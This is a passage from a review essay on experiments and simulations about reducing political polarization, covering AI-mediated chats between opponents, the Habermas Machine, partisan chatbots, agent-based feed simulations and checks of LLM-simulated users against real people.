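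Diverse Approval, which Milli and Thorburn helped to build, had a partial safeguard of this kind. It replaced political posts only with other political posts and kept them at 15% or more of the feed, but a post about repairing highways could still replace one about abortion. The experiment by Burton and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing three posts for each topic separately, so everyone read about all six topics.

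## Experiments with AI in conversations between opponents

Reordering a feed changes what people read about their opponents, but it does not get them talking. Other researchers have put software into the conversation. The software can create contact by pairing two opponents or helping them phrase their messages. It can support bridging as agreement by drafting statements that a divided group might accept. It can also provide synthetic contact by playing an absent opponent.

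### An app that pairs opponents

For *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform* (2023), Combs, Tierney and colleagues built a phone app called DiscussIt. In early 2020 the survey firm YouGov offered Democrats and Republicans money to test it, without mentioning politics. An invitation code silently matched each user with someone from the other party, and the two exchanged anonymous messages about immigration or gun control for up to a week. A placebo group wrote an essay from the same prompts, so that both groups had thought about the topic. Several days after the chats, everyone took what looked like an unrelated health survey, which included 21 questions about the topic and the two parties.

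The analysis covers 1,419 people. Among those who completed at least ten exchanges because of the offer, polarization fell by 0.22 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.41). Positions on the topic moderated by a statistically significant 0.19 standard deviations. Feelings about the parties moderated by 0.14, which was not statistically significant.

Republicans changed by 0.38 standard deviations and Democrats by 0.09, though the difference could be chance (p = 0.12). Bail, who also worked on this experiment, had earlier found that Republicans moved to the right after a month of liberal tweets. Combs and colleagues suggest that people find common ground more easily with an ordinary member of the other party than with its politicians. But the app's users could also reply, unlike the participants in Bail's earlier study, so the two experiments don't show whether it mattered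 more who was speaking or whether people could answer.

The effect was 0.25 when the app correctly showed the partner as a member of the other party, 0.26 when it falsely showed the partner as a member of the user's own party, and 0.15 (not significant) when it showed no party. The groups were too small to compare these effects reliably. People whose partners wrote more civilly also depolarized more, but the experiment did not randomize civility, and friendly users may get friendlier replies.

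Two things weaken the main result. The researchers at first failed to ask the control group whether its members would download an app, so they had to survey them again to find comparable people. According to FORRT's *Reducing political polarization in the United States with a mobile chat platform*, an entry in a database of replications, Lacko and Prošek (2025) reproduced the calculations, but their Bayesian reanalysis favored an effect over no effect for only two of the results.

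### An assistant that rewrites messages

People using DiscussIt wrote their messages without help. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, tested whether a language model could improve such messages. In October 2022 they paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws for an online chat. In about two thirds of the conversations, chosen at random, one partner had an assistant based on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. At every other turn, the assistant offered three ways to rephrase the message the person was about to send. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was more polite. The person could send any of these, edit them or keep the original.

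People accepted the suggestions about two thirds of the time. The rewritten messages were more polite and acknowledged the other side more, but covered the same topics. The partners who received them rated the quality of the conversation 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, on questions such as whether they had felt heard and understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on what Argyle and colleagues call democratic reciprocity, the willingness to respect political opponents and let them argue their case. People with the assistant did not rate their conversations higher than people in ordinary chats did, but their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners'. Neither group's views on gun laws changed more than in ordinary chats.

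In the longest conversations, the partners' gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. Only 44% of participants were in chats that ran to full length, so this figure comes from fairly patient people. Argyle and colleagues compared them with people in equally long chats without an assistant. This comparison is fair if the suggestions did not affect who stayed, and several of their tests support this assumption.

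A person still chose to send the assistant's messages, and software that posts on someone's behalf may not work as well. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three "seniors" and one "junior". In some groups, an AI posted its own counterarguments. In others, it paraphrased the junior's private messages and mixed them with its own arguments to hide who had written them. The seniors discounted these messages because a machine had posted them, and the juniors felt ignored. Across all conditions, including groups with no AI, 80% of decisions followed the seniors' preference. With 24 groups, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but anonymity seems to have reduced the juniors' influence.

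### A mediator that drafts group statements

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built the "Habermas Machine" at Google DeepMind and tested it with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). It is named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants each dealt privately with the software and never spoke to one another, as may happen when a human mediator moves between the parties to a dispute in separate rooms.

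A round on one question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, took about 15 minutes:

1. Each of about five people wrote a short opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, trained on earlier participants' ratings, predicted how each member would rank the candidates from the opinion that the member had written.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings, and the software showed the group the leading candidates.
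5. The members ranked these statements, and each wrote a critique of the winner.
6. The software used the critiques to produce revised statements, and the members voted again.

The software thus holds a simulated election before the real one. The voting rule has a property called independence of clones, which means that nearly identical statements do not split the vote and let a less popular one win. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay on the system, attributes the statements' popularity mostly to the simulated election. Although the second model was a version of Chinchilla, a small and dated language model, it predicted people's preferences better than a much larger model without the special training.

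### How the statements compared with human ones

To compare the software with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the software's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The software's statements were longer (126 words versus 105), but the members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. Outside judges found them clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarized the group's opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

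The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, so the experiment does not show that software beats an experienced mediator. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed more. The software took seconds, while the mediators took several minutes.

Participants preferred the statements revised using their critiques to the originals in 64% to 68% of choices. People might prefer a revision just because they had worked on it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but one version of the software ignored them. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

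### Whether the groups became less divided

Participants also rated their own positions before and after the session. The researchers measured a group's agreement as

A = |a − d| / n

where a members agree with a proposal, d disagree, and n is the size of the group. A group of five split three to two scores 20%, and one split four to one scores 60%. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average. This is what would happen if one group in five went from three-to-two to four-to-one and the rest stayed the same. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%.

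Another 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and their agreement did not change. This control separates the effect of mediation from that of reading other people's opinions, and it fits the weak effects found in experiments that only showed people opposing views. It does not show which part of the mediation worked, because people who saw group statements also voted on them, wrote critiques and learned what the group could accept. Some may have changed their views to conform, though participants almost never reported unwanted pressure in surveys. Groups converged to a similar degree when they preferred a human mediator's statement to the software's, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

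People moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%. To see whether the statements themselves favored the majority, Tessler and colleagues converted all the texts into numbers, placed them on a line from "disagree" to "agree", and fitted

s = w·m + (1 − w)·M

Here s is the position of the group statement, m and M are the positions of the minority and majority opinions, and w is the minority's weight. Minorities made up 29% of members on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the statements revised after the critiques, slightly more than their share.

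In April and May 2023, the researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly of 200 people who matched the UK population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. Every group discussed the same nine questions, and opinion shifted in the same direction across groups on five of them. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. The evidence for the other three shifts was weaker, and views on Brexit did not change.

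No participants discussed these questions without the software, so the shifts could come from spending an hour thinking about them. The software's own bias could also have moved the groups' views. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the slant of the statements and the direction in which people moved (p = 0.15), which makes a large bias unlikely but does not rule out a small one.

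### Is consensus the right goal?

Several critics object to the aim of the Habermas Machine more than to its results. In *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, Volpe questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces. According to the summary in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discourse, not as the goal of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that a statement can record a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of an unresolved disagreement.

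Another critic, Palomo Hernández, argues that choosing what to optimize already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. Suppose four of five people would rate one statement 7 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it 2, while all five would rate another statement 5. A rule that maximizes the average rating picks the first statement, which averages 6, even though one person dislikes it. A rule that protects the least satisfied member picks the second. Choosing between these two kinds of rule is a political decision, and an earlier version of the system let its designers make it.

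The position paper *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends software that finds agreement among positions people have written over software that writes the consensus itself, because generated statements may replace the deliberation they are supposed to help. On this view, Polis, where participants vote on one another's statements, is preferable to the Habermas Machine. But a mediator is most useful when a group's members have written nothing that they all accept.

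A related experiment suggests that reflecting with an AI before a group discussion makes people change their opinions earlier, but not by more overall. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) compared participants who reflected on an issue with an AI before the discussion, participants who used fixed reflection materials, and a control group that did neither. From start to finish, their opinions moved by nearly the same amount, 0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points respectively on a seven-point scale. AI users shifted by 0.42 points before the discussion, compared with 0.24 in the control group, whose opinions moved mostly during the discussion. The early shift could reflect careful thought or steering by the AI.

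The system's main promise is that it could work for large groups, but this has had little testing. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* outlines a way for 1,000 residents to deliberate. They would divide into 100 virtual tables of ten, and the software would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at each level. Statements written to win approval from a very large group might be short and bland, according to the same essay. The Habermas Machine also doesn't check facts, so a misinformed group can get a misinformed statement.

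Participants must also still read, write and vote. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the real limit on such systems and proposes that people delegate deliberation to AI representatives. But in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026), language models that took the places of people in recorded discussions, starting from those people's beliefs, ended in agreement more often than the people had. AI representatives might therefore make the public appear more united than it is, and minority views would be lost.

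### Bots that stand in for the other side

Many people will not talk to an opponent. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, by Benjamin Lira Luttges and colleagues, reports five experiments, with 3,960 American partisans, on whether a chatbot can take the opponent's place.

The first experiment measured how strongly 608 people wanted to avoid the conversation. They chose repeatedly between talking about immigration for three minutes with a member of the other party and contemplating their own death for some number of minutes. The software adjusted the length of the second task after each choice until the two options seemed equally bad. That point was 9.65 minutes with a human opponent and 5.06 with a bot. Participants had to carry out their final choice, so they had a reason to answer honestly. The software started everyone at ten minutes, which may have pulled both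 figures upward but cannot explain the gap between them.

In the second experiment, 500 people spent ten minutes putting questions about environmental policy to a bot that represented the other party. Their warmth toward that party rose by 4.3 points on the thermometer, equal in size to nearly eight years of the American trend in this measure. Their estimates of its views became more accurate by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. The experiment had no control group, so answering the same questions twice may account for some of these changes.

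The bots exaggerated the difference between the parties. On a scale from 1 to 5, real Republicans scored 3.73 for environmental concern and the Republican bot 3.08, while real Democrats scored 4.15 and the Democratic bot 4.58. Lira Luttges and colleagues argue that an inaccurate bot still helps if it is less wrong than the person talking to it. This fits the Democrats, whose estimates of Republicans were off by 1.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 for the Republican bot. It doesn't fit the Republicans, who became more accurate even though their initial estimates were off by only 0.24, compared with 0.56 for the Democratic bot. Perhaps they moved only part of the way toward the bot. Whatever the reason, an exaggerated bot risks misleading people who already understand the other side fairly well.

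The third experiment added controls. Democrats talked to a Republican bot, argued with a bot about cats and dogs, or played the arcade game Space Invaders. Afterward, they rated their warmth toward Republicans at 29.2, 17.0 and 17.1, respectively. After the researchers excluded some participants, such as those who had repeatedly switched browser tabs, the groups contained 198, 244 and 237 people. If the original groups were equal in size, the researchers removed many more people from the Republican bot group than from the others, and those who remained may have been more tolerant of Republicans. This is less of a concern in the fifth experiment, also with Democrats only, which measured warmth before the chat and still found that the Republican bot raised it by 9.75 points more than the cats-and-dogs bot.

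The fourth experiment tested the behavior of 1,069 people from both parties. After five minutes with either an opposing bot or the cats-and-dogs bot, they chose whether to spend three minutes with a real opponent or contemplating death. Of those who had met the opposing bot, 67% chose the opponent, compared with 61% of the others (p = 0.025). The difference is small, but it is the best evidence in these experiments that a bot can lead people toward human contact instead of replacing it.

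It is less certain why the conversations work. Lira Luttges and colleagues had a language model score all the chats, and found that the opposing bots differed from the control bots mostly in how often they contradicted stereotypes, not in friendliness. But a bot that talks about cats and dogs has no occasion to contradict a stereotype about Republicans, so the comparison nearly guarantees this result. The second experiment provides better evidence, because participants whose beliefs became more accurate also warmed more to the other side.

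### Opponents who agree and allies who disagree

A Republican who talks to a Democrat about guns usually disagrees, so it is hard to tell whether the party or the disagreement caused the reaction. Chatbots allow researchers to vary the two separately. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Americans write down their position on an issue they cared about. Each then chatted briefly with a bot that claimed to belong to their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them.

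The table compares three of the groups with the people whose bot was an ally that agreed with them. Warmth is in thermometer points, and the two values marked ≈ are differences between the other figures in their rows.

| The bot played | Affective polarization | Warmth toward own party | Warmth toward the other party | Satisfaction with the chat (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent who agreed | −5.29 | −1.03 | +4.27 | −0.28 |
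| An ally who disagreed | −3.12 | −2.28 | ≈ +0.8 | −0.80 |
| An opponent who disagreed | −3.02 | ≈ −0.7 | +2.28 | −0.71 |

Kim and colleagues expected surprising encounters to have the most effect, and encounters with an opponent who agreed did. Encounters with an ally who disagreed narrowed the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties, but mostly by making them cooler toward their own, which few people would call reconciliation. DiscussIt may also have made users cooler toward their own party when it presented an opponent as a member of that party.

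The effect of the bot that disagreed is doubtful, because it disappeared when the researchers analyzed only the participants who had correctly identified the bot's position. The researchers suspect that their instruction to stay civil made even this bot seem agreeable.

Every figure in the table is relative to a flattering conversation, since no group went without a chat. If talking to an ally who agrees makes people more partisan, part of the 5.29-point difference is harm from that conversation, which the other bots avoided. Kim and colleagues defend the comparison on the grounds that most political talk is between people who agree. A group that talked to nobody would be a more useful baseline for a platform deciding whether to add such a bot.

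The chats that reduced polarization were also less enjoyable, and the pooled result of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge showed the same pattern. A bot that pleases users by agreeing with them will tend to act like the ally in this experiment.

### Whether people's own opinions change

In several of these experiments, people felt differently about opponents without changing their minds on the issue. Argyle and colleagues found no extra change in views on gun laws, and Kim and colleagues found that people's positions became neither more nor less extreme. Perceptions changed much more, and after talking to an opponent who agreed, people placed the other party 11.3 points closer to their own position on a 100-point scale. Levy found a similar pattern with news subscriptions, which warmed people's feelings but did not change their opinions.

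The pattern has exceptions. In DiscussIt, positions on the topic moved at least as much as feelings did. Groups that used the Habermas Machine converged, although participants reported no change in their view in 60% of rounds. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people in which bots argued against participants' most polarized opinions. Participants who talked with these bots ended up with less extreme views than those who chatted about something nonpolitical. Only a bot that also accepted other positions and asked questions made them feel warmer toward people who disagreed with them.

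Part of the difference may lie in what the researchers asked. Kim and colleagues had people rate a summary of a statement they had written and checked minutes before, which few would disown so soon. The Habermas Machine's participants answered questions chosen for them, and may not have held firm opinions on some of these. Their opinions on Brexit, which were presumably firmer, did not change. Bots that argue for a position, including chatbots built to persuade, can change people's opinions, but bots that only explain or rephrase seem to leave most opinions unchanged.

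### How long the effects last

| Experiment | Last measurement | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Tessler and colleagues | Right after the session | Unknown beyond that day |
| Combs and colleagues | Several days after the chats | 0.22 standard deviations |
| Lira Luttges and colleagues | One week | 1.0 of the initial 9.75 points, not significant |
| Kim and colleagues | Four weeks or more | One perception of people's own party |
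| Argyle and colleagues | Nearly three months | No detectable effect |

Synthetic contact probably still had a small effect after a week, but the estimate depends on the method. The researchers' planned analysis gives 1.03 points (95% confidence interval −0.41 to 2.47), or 0.05 standard deviations. Averages are a poor summary because many Democrats rated Republicans at or near zero, and a comparison of people's ranks suggests that about a fifth of the effect remained. An exploratory analysis that adds the follow-up to the third experiment gives 0.12 standard deviations, with most of the effect among the more extreme half of partisans.

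In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the only effect that lasted was a change in how people saw their own side. Those who had chatted with an ally who disagreed still placed their party 3.9 points further from their own position, down from 5.4 just after the chat. People may have remembered this better because it was about a group they know well, but the experiment measured so many outcomes that it could also be chance.

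The fading has two possible explanations. People may have changed, then returned to their old attitudes as ordinary life and the news reinforced them. Or they may never have changed much, and gave warmer answers because they had just finished a polite chat and could guess what the researchers hoped for. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit both explanations. DiscussIt is best protected against the second, since its final survey came days later and seemed to be about health. But its only follow-up fell within the two weeks in which Holliday and colleagues found that most such treatments wear off.

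The effects of conversations between people can be short-lived. Lira Luttges and colleagues cite an experiment by Santoro and Broockman in which opponents who described their perfect day to each other became less polarized, while those who debated their disagreements did not. The reduction in polarization disappeared within three months.

People can talk to a bot again the next week at almost no cost. Lira Luttges and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both suggest that repetition might make the change last, but neither group tested this. The "booster shots" in the experiments by Holliday and colleagues are a discouraging precedent. The extra 6% of people who went on to choose a real opponent may be a better prospect, if some of those conversations led to lasting ties. The experiment did not track whether they did.

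## Simulations of bridging in whole networks

Most of the field experiments treated scattered individuals. If a platform changed everyone's feed, writers might post differently, new ties would form, and each person's reaction would affect what others saw next. *Consensus or conflict?*, a review of research on recommender systems, found stronger evidence about what people are exposed to than about such feedback loops or attitudes.

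Outside researchers can rarely test a change on a whole platform, so some simulate one instead. An agent-based model represents many people who influence one another. Each person follows fixed rules or, in newer work, is controlled by a language model. The results are only as reliable as the assumptions about how people behave.

### How friend suggestions create echo chambers

Twitter and Facebook tend to recommend friends of friends. Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, simulated the long-term effect on opinions, using a model in which bridging means contact. They found that recommending people with many shared friends produces networks that polarize easily, even if nobody is trying to avoid disagreement.

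Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, extend this work with a model that includes the 2021 rule for suggestions as a special case. Each person i has an opinion xᵢ, which is positive on one side of an issue, negative on the other, and further from zero the more extreme it is. At each step the opinion becomes

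xᵢ(t+1) = γ xᵢ(t) + (K / kᵢ) Σⱼ tanh(α xⱼ(t))

The sum runs over i's kᵢ friends. With γ = 0.99, an opinion fades by 1% a step if nobody reinforces it. K = 0.1 sets the strength of friends' influence, and α = 0.3 sets how fast that influence grows as a friend's opinion becomes more extreme. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, which limits the influence of any one extremist.

With these values, a person whose friends all hold strong views on one side ends up near 10, the most extreme opinion possible. If 80% of the friends stay near 10 and 20% near −10, the person settles at about 6, and an even split brings the person back to 0.

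Friendships change too. At each step, everyone receives one suggestion, accepts it and drops an existing friend at random. The chance that the recommender suggests person j to person i is proportional to

[nᵢⱼ (1 − 2ε) + ε]^η

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of friends they share, and ε is a little noise, so the algorithm occasionally suggests someone with no shared friends. The exponent η controls how much shared friends matter. If η is 0, suggestions are random. If it is 1, someone with four shared friends is about four times as likely to appear as someone with one, and if it is 3, about 64 times as likely.

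Suppose one circle of friends is slightly tighter than the rest of the network. The recommender will mostly suggest that its members befriend others in the circle. They will sometimes drop friends from outside it, and the recommender will rarely replace those with other outsiders. Eventually the circle loses contact with everyone else. Its members then influence only each other and drift together toward one extreme, while another circle may drift toward the other.

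With random suggestions, the population stays connected and reaches consensus, but in this model the consensus is extreme. Dantas Franco and colleagues define polarization as the standard deviation of opinions, so a population of extremists who all agree scores zero. They therefore also report radicalization, the average distance from neutral.

They then mixed the shared-friends rule with one that suggests people of similar opinion. Either rule polarized the population if it was strong enough, but the opinion rule did so at a lower strength and split the network into two groups of about equal size. The shared-friends rule produced one large group and many small ones that had no contact with it.

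When the opinion rule was already strong, adding a weak shared-friends rule kept the network connected and made opinions less extreme. This worked best with η below 0.4, where someone with four shared friends is less than twice as likely to be suggested as someone with one. These suggestions are fairly close to random, which may be why they helped.

Users in the model accept every suggestion, but real users, such as those on aNobii, ignore most of the strangers suggested to them. Recommending people from distant social circles would therefore probably have a much weaker effect on a real platform than in the model.

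### Why models disagree about contact

A different kind of model gives a similar result for friend suggestions. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) uses an adaptive voter model, in which people either adopt a neighbor's opinion or replace that neighbor with a new contact. The network ended up more polarized and fragmented when people chose new contacts from friends of friends than when they could connect with anyone who shared their opinion.

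Simulations give more mixed results on contact between opposing groups. *How out-group animosity can shape partisan divisions* models people who tend to adopt what their own group does and avoid what the other group does. With attraction to one's own group set at 0.7 and aversion to the other at 0.5, about 90% of both groups adopted the same new behavior when most ties were within groups, and about 80% did when ties were evenly mixed. When slightly more than half of the ties crossed group lines, one group adopted the behavior and the other rejected it.

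A simple calculation may explain the finding. If 60% of a person's ties are with the other group, aversion is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and attraction is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, so aversion is stronger. Few real networks are that mixed, so the finding is a weak argument against adding some ties between groups that have almost none.

Santos, Lelkes and Levin also modeled a population in which some people move toward the views of opponents they meet and others move away from them. Connecting people with few shared friends still moderated opinions. According to the literature review in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Mäs and Bischofberger found that whether personalized feeds polarize people depends largely on the opinion model the researcher chooses. Simulations therefore cannot settle whether contact with opponents moderates people or backfires,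 because researchers must assume how people respond to it. The field experiments are better evidence on that point, and most found little backfire.

In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), language-model agents became more polarized with recommendations than when they interacted only with their neighbors. This was partly because the recommendations gave them more posts to read. When the researchers equalized the number of posts, the difference shrank but did not disappear.

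### Language-model users on three feeds

Simple rules cannot produce conversations, so *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, to play 500 social media users. Each persona had the demographics, party, news sources and hobbies of a respondent to the American National Election Studies. The agents shared news stories from July 1, 2020, and then liked and commented on one another's posts for about one simulated day.

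The researchers ran the same 500 personas on three feeds. The first showed each persona the most popular posts from the 30 accounts it followed, which mostly had similar politics. The second showed the most popular posts from anyone. The third, a bridging feed, ranked posts by the number of likes from the party opposed to the author's. This ranking is close to Ovadya's proposal and treats bridging as agreement.

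The study measures interaction between parties with the E–I index,

E–I = (E − I) / (E + I)

where E is the number of interactions between parties and I the number within them. The table converts the index to the share of interactions that crossed party lines, which is (1 + E–I) / 2. Toxicity is the Perspective API's score for rude or disrespectful language.

| Feed | Comments across party lines | Likes across party lines | Toxicity |
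|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed users | 6% | 2% | 0.09 |
| Popular posts from anyone | 15% | 11% | 0.13 |
| Posts liked by the other party | 67% | 41% | 0.07 |

The second feed was nearly 50% more toxic than the first because agents replied to posts that upset them, and the replies made those posts more visible. An experiment that changes the feeds of scattered users would mostly miss this feedback loop. The bridging feed avoided it because angry replies did not count toward a post's rank. The posts it promoted tended to be about issues that cut across party lines, such as LGBTQ representation in country music.

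The share of likes across party lines was high partly because the feed selected posts that had already received such likes. The low toxicity is more informative, although companies train language models to be polite. Törnberg and colleagues note that toxicity in the second feed was about average for American tweets in English, which is somewhat reassuring. They give one figure per feed, with no margin of error.

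The simulation did not measure opinions or feelings toward the other party. It covered only one day, and its agents did not learn what the algorithm rewarded, so it did not test Ovadya's argument that writers would adapt.

### Six remedies on a simulated platform

Two years later, Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, let the network form during the simulation. Their 500 agents started with similar personas and could write posts, repost others' posts and follow one another over 10,000 steps. Each feed had ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five widely reposted ones from other accounts. Most runs used GPT-4o-mini, and two other models produced the same general patterns.

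The unmodified platform developed three problems. Only about 8% of ties crossed party lines (an E–I index of −0.84). The top 10% of users had 75% to 80% of all followers. Users with more extreme politics had slightly more followers (a correlation of 0.11). The researchers then tried six remedies, running each one five times.

| Remedy | Followers of the most-followed user | What eased | What grew worse |
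|---|---|---|---|
| None | 203 | – | – |
| Newest posts first | 56 | Concentration of attention, sharply | Advantage of extreme users |
| Widely reposted posts shown less | 132 | Concentration of attention | Little |
| Posts from the other party shown more | 188 | Little | Little |
| Posts with a constructive tone shown more | 168 | Advantage of extreme users; party separation, slightly | Concentration of attention, slightly |
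| Follower and repost counts hidden | 190 | Little | Little |
| Biographies hidden | 192 | Little | Concentration of attention, slightly |

Larooij and Törnberg call their fourth remedy bridging. Like Uprank Bridging in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, it rewards tone rather than approval by both parties. The remedy raised the share of ties that crossed party lines from 8% to 13%, the largest improvement of any remedy, but one of the five unmodified runs also reached 13% by chance. The top user lost followers, yet overall attention became more concentrated because a small set of high-scoring posts got most of the visibility.

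Showing more posts from the other party did almost nothing, because agents kept engaging with their own side, as people did in Levy's and Nyhan's experiments. This result contrasts with that of the 2023 bridging feed, which showed posts from the other party only if that party's opponents already liked them. The two studies also measured different behaviors, likes and follows, and liking an opponent's post is a smaller step than following the opponent.

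Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may be built into platforms where reposts determine whom people discover and follow, and that they arise even without recommendation algorithms. Their design only partly supports this, because half of the unmodified feed consisted of popular posts from strangers, which is a simple recommendation algorithm. The chronological feed is a better test. Party separation persisted there and extreme users gained influence, which supports their conclusion, but attention became much less concentrated.

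They describe the measured effects as upper bounds because they applied each remedy more strongly than a real platform would. But the ranking changes affected only the five posts from strangers, so a remedy that also reordered posts from followed accounts could have a larger effect.

### How many bots are best

Other researchers simulate bots that are part of the network alongside people. Fu, Chen and Christakis (2026), in *On the optimal integration of intelligent agents into network systems*, worked out mathematically how many such bots would best promote cooperation. Like the separating bots in Christakis's laboratory games, these bots help mainly by protecting cooperators from defectors, and they do not connect social groups.

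As in those games, a player who cooperates loses c per neighbor and gives each neighbor a benefit b. Everyone in the model has k neighbors. From time to time, a randomly chosen person copies a neighbor's behavior, and is somewhat more likely to copy one who earns more. Bots occupy random places in the network, and in the basic model nobody copies them. Neutral bots neither give nor take anything. Reciprocating bots cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

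Without bots, cooperators make up more than half of the population in the long run only if b/c is greater than k. If it is not, the smallest share of reciprocating bots that brings cooperation above half is

p* = (k c/b − 1) / (k − 1)

The minimum for neutral bots is higher, because it equals the minimum for reciprocating bots divided by c/b. In the main example, k is 4 and b is 3.5 times c, so cooperation narrowly fails without bots. The formulas give a minimum of about 5% for reciprocating bots and 17% for neutral ones.

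The best share of bots was far higher, between 40% and 50% of the network. With the values from the example, the study's approximate formula for long-run cooperation gives 42% cooperators without bots, 56% with the best share of neutral bots and 78% with the best share of reciprocating bots. It gives 69% with only 20% reciprocating bots, so a platform could get much of the benefit with far fewer bots than the optimum.

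Neutral bots help simply by occupying positions in the network. A person with four neighbors, two of them neutral bots, has only two people to help, and a benefit 3.5 times the cost of helping is enough to sustain cooperation among so few. If there are too many bots, though, cooperators cannot form clusters, and defectors have few successful cooperators to copy. As bots fill nearly the whole network, cooperation returns to 50%, the level expected by chance.

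The evidence that an optimum exists is stronger than the evidence for its exact value. Fu and colleagues found one in several kinds of game, and when language models acted as the bots and used more varied strategies. But the formulas assume that earnings have only a tiny effect on whom people copy and that ties never change. In the shape-description experiment by Chen, Liu and colleagues, a share of one third was already harmful.

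### How closely simulated users match real ones

Researchers have started to check simulated users against real people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), Li, Wertz and colleagues created 13,835 agents with GPT-4o-mini and showed them feeds of 40 real tweets. Some feeds had two or four extra news posts. They compared the results with a 2024 experiment by Yu and colleagues that increased the share of news in people's YouTube recommendations.

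To account for the different increases in exposure to news, Li and colleagues divided the rise in news's share of engagement by the rise in its share of the feed. The ratio was 1.36 for the people on YouTube, 1.33 for agents who saw two extra posts and 1.11 for agents who saw four. They regard this as close agreement. However, users who clicked on posts at random would have a ratio of 1, because news's share of their engagement would rise by the same amount as its share of the feed. The experiments also measured different behavior: watching videos on YouTube, and liking, sharing, commenting or following in the simulation.

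The simulation's most striking result, which has no such check, is that moving two news posts to the top of the feed increased engagement with news about sevenfold compared with adding them at random positions. But 70% of the control group's engagement went to the first three posts, whatever they were about. People also favor the top of a feed, but a language model reads the whole feed as one text and may give too much weight to its beginning. Li and colleagues therefore advise caution about the size of the effect. The same weakness could distort other simulations of feed ranking.

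Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested a step that many simulations repeat, in which a person reads other people's comments and updates their opinion. They asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, showed them three Reddit comments on each and asked again. Each of six language models then simulated every participant, using that person's demographics, personality and initial opinion.

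Five of the six models showed no significant overall bias in the final opinions, but errors about individuals were large, averaging between 0.64 and 0.90 points on a five-point scale across the six models. The models gave too many neutral answers, changed their opinions more often than people did but by smaller amounts, and could not predict which comments people would find convincing. They failed altogether without the participants' initial opinions, and demographic and personality details did not compensate.

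These errors matter more in a long simulation. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which each round starts from opinions the model produced in the previous one, so even a population that began with real people's views gradually stops resembling them. Agents that lean toward neutral answers could also make a bridging feed look more effective than it would be with real partisans.

Other checks give mixed results. *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026) cites large replication efforts in which simulated participants showed larger effects than people did. Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, tested how well models imitate X users in English and German, and argue that researchers should validate a simulation in the setting for which they fitted its parts. A model that imitates American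 tweets well may therefore imitate German ones poorly.

Li and colleagues propose a stricter test, in which researchers record a simulation's predictions before running the experiment on people. The studies of bridging feeds allow only a rough comparison between simulations and experiments. Törnberg and colleagues' simulated feed greatly increased friendly interaction between the parties, while Diverse Approval, the most similar real feed, had no significant effect on polarization and reduced engagement. Both results could be right, because the simulation's measure was likes and comments, while polarization in the field experiment was measured by surveying attitudes.

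## How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Törnberg and colleagues simulated a platform that ranked posts by approval from the opposing party. Community Notes on X has applied a related idea to real people's ratings since 2022. In this section, "bridging" means agreement.

### The majority rule and its replacement

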